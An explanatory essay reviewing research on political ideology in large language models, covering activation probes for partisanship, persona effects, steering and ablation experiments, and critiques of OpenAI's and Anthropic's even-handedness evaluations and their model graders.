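Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three small models to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians who served between 2019 and 2021. They then trained probes on the models' activations to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard ideal-point estimate based on roll-call votes. For politicians left out of the training, the best single probes' predictions had rank correlations of about 0.85 with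 the real scores. With randomly shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15.

Polarisation makes this result look more precise than it is. If the two parties were the same size and didn't overlap on DW-NOMINATE, a probe that detected only party and ordered the members of each party at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.75. Reaching 0.85 would require a rank correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. The probes probably detect more than party, but they are much better at telling Democrats from Republicans than at telling a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one.

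Kim and colleagues then applied the same probes, without retraining, to statements in the style of 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant, so the probes had picked up something more general than politicians' names. When the researchers added the probe's direction to a model's activations as it wrote, the text became more liberal or more conservative as intended, most reliably on immigration and abortion.

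*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probe gave the Republican tweet the more Republican score in 94.5 per cent of random pairs of one Republican and one Democratic tweet. When asked directly, the model named the author's party correctly for 64.4 per cent of the tweets. The two percentages measure different things, and many tweets have no political content, but Tam concludes that the model's activations contain much more partisan information than its answers do.

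A direction that predicts party may also reflect other things that differ between left and right. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a single left-right direction can mix several concepts. The single direction's accuracy fell on a new kind of data, while probes for separate political dimensions stayed accurate. Kim and colleagues add that a single left-right line may work less well for countries less polarised than the United States.

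### Representing a dimension and having a position on it

A successful probe shows that a model represents the difference between left and right, but not the model's own political position. A historian may know which senators were conservative without being a conservative, and a model needs the same information to write a convincing speech for either party.

O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-3.5 to give American senators numerical scores from left to right. The scores correlated highly with DW-NOMINATE and with two other measures, one based on campaign donations and one on the senators' speeches and tweets. This is good convergent evidence for using the model as a measuring instrument, but not evidence about the model's own politics, because a left-wing judge and a right-wing judge could both put Bernie Sanders far to the left. The training data may also have included published ideology scores,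 although O'Hagan and Schein found that models could recognise political leanings in stories they had made up themselves.

Researchers could try to estimate a model's own position by applying a probe to text the model writes without a persona. Kim and colleagues did this for essays on policy issues, and the readings for Mistral 7B suggested a possible conservative skew. Yet when they asked the same model for statements of belief, raters placed those statements on the liberal side on average. The two tasks differ, so both results could be right. But the probe's zero point comes from the politicians it was trained on, and there is no particular reason for zero to mean neutral in an essay.

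Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee came closer to separating the two questions in *Persona Perspectives* (2026). They used pairs of opposite words to find a liberal-conservative direction and a good-bad direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They then measured where 9,493 common words fell along each.

| Instruction to the model | Relationship between the two directions |
| --- | --- |
| None | None (r = 0.02) |
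| Respond as a helpful assistant | Weak (r = 0.21) |
| Respond as a liberal Democrat | Words closer to "liberal" are closer to "good" (r = 0.75) |
| Respond as a conservative Republican | Words closer to "conservative" are closer to "good" (r = 0.79) |

The liberal-conservative direction exists in all four conditions, but it becomes strongly connected to approval only when the model plays a partisan. This connection is a better candidate for what it means to hold a position than the direction alone. The changes were similar across the eight models that Kozlowski and colleagues tested, and resembled differences between liberal and conservative American texts.

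The near-zero correlation without a persona doesn't prove that the model is neutral, because it describes single words. A model could favour higher taxes and legal abortion without rating words associated with "liberal" as good. Llama 3.1 8B was among the most liberal models on Aldahoul and colleagues' Supreme Court scale. If both results hold, its liberal answers don't depend on a general preference for whatever sounds liberal.

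If a model's political position is located in the partisan direction, removing that direction should make the model neutral. Tam tried this on 150 prompts, with mixed results. A sentence about Bernie Sanders became a plain biographical description, but one about Medicare for All still ended with a conservative argument, and one about repealing Obamacare still ended with a liberal one. Tam suggests that a lean from training may be spread across the whole model, so removing a single direction can't eliminate it, or that one direction may capture only part of how the model represents partisanship.

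Steering is the closest method so far to the kind of causal test that Sühr and colleagues describe, but validating an ideology scale would also require checking that the steered model's questionnaire score changes along with the text it generates.

### Even-handedness as a different construct

Companies that develop models have moved away from measuring ideology. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests such as the PCT cover only a narrow part of everyday use. OpenAI instead wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each response from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

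- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- declining to answer without a good reason

This measures how a model treats its users, which is a separate matter from where it stands.

| What the model does | Average left-right position | Even-handedness |
| --- | --- | --- |
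| Gives every user the same left-wing opinion | Left | Low |
| Amplifies each user's own politics | Centre, if its users are balanced | Low |
| Gives both sides equally good help | Centre | High |

A score of this kind does not show whether a model favours the left or the right, so two models with the same score may lean in opposite directions. The second row of the table also shows that a model can be perfectly centrist on average and still behave in ways that OpenAI counts as biased.

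On this measure, OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than earlier ones, and that charged liberal questions distorted responses more than charged conservative questions did. It also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in normal use show signs of political bias. That figure depends on how often people ask about politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

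Measures of even-handedness need validation as much as measures of ideology do, starting with content validity. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so someone has to decide which questions qualify. The company also wrote the reference responses that illustrate objectivity and used them to check the grader. The grader can therefore be very accurate by OpenAI's standard and still seem unfair to many users.

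Comparing the two political sides also requires questions of equal difficulty. In one of OpenAI's charged liberal questions, the user accuses the government of racism and mentions dying children, while in the conservative counterpart, the user asks why the military isn't securing the border. If the liberal questions are more emotional, the greater effect of liberal prompts reflects the questions rather than the model. This is another form of the unequal intercepts problem. People from both parties could rate how charged each question is, and researchers could then compare only questions with similar ratings.

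The grader is another source of error. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often GPT-5 thinking agrees with human raters, and the grader is also one of the models under evaluation. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* grades responses in pairs, one for each political side, and its appendix compares Claude graders with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The two differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders therefore applied different definitions of even-handedness, and a company's choice of grader can change a competitor's score.

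Users could provide a check from outside the companies. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change can make many models' responses more neutral and more trusted. Perceived slant is also an imperfect standard, because partisans often see balanced reporting as hostile to their side. A good test would show people from both parties the same pairs of responses, without naming the model, and check whether the pairs the grader calls even-handed are the ones both groups consider fair.
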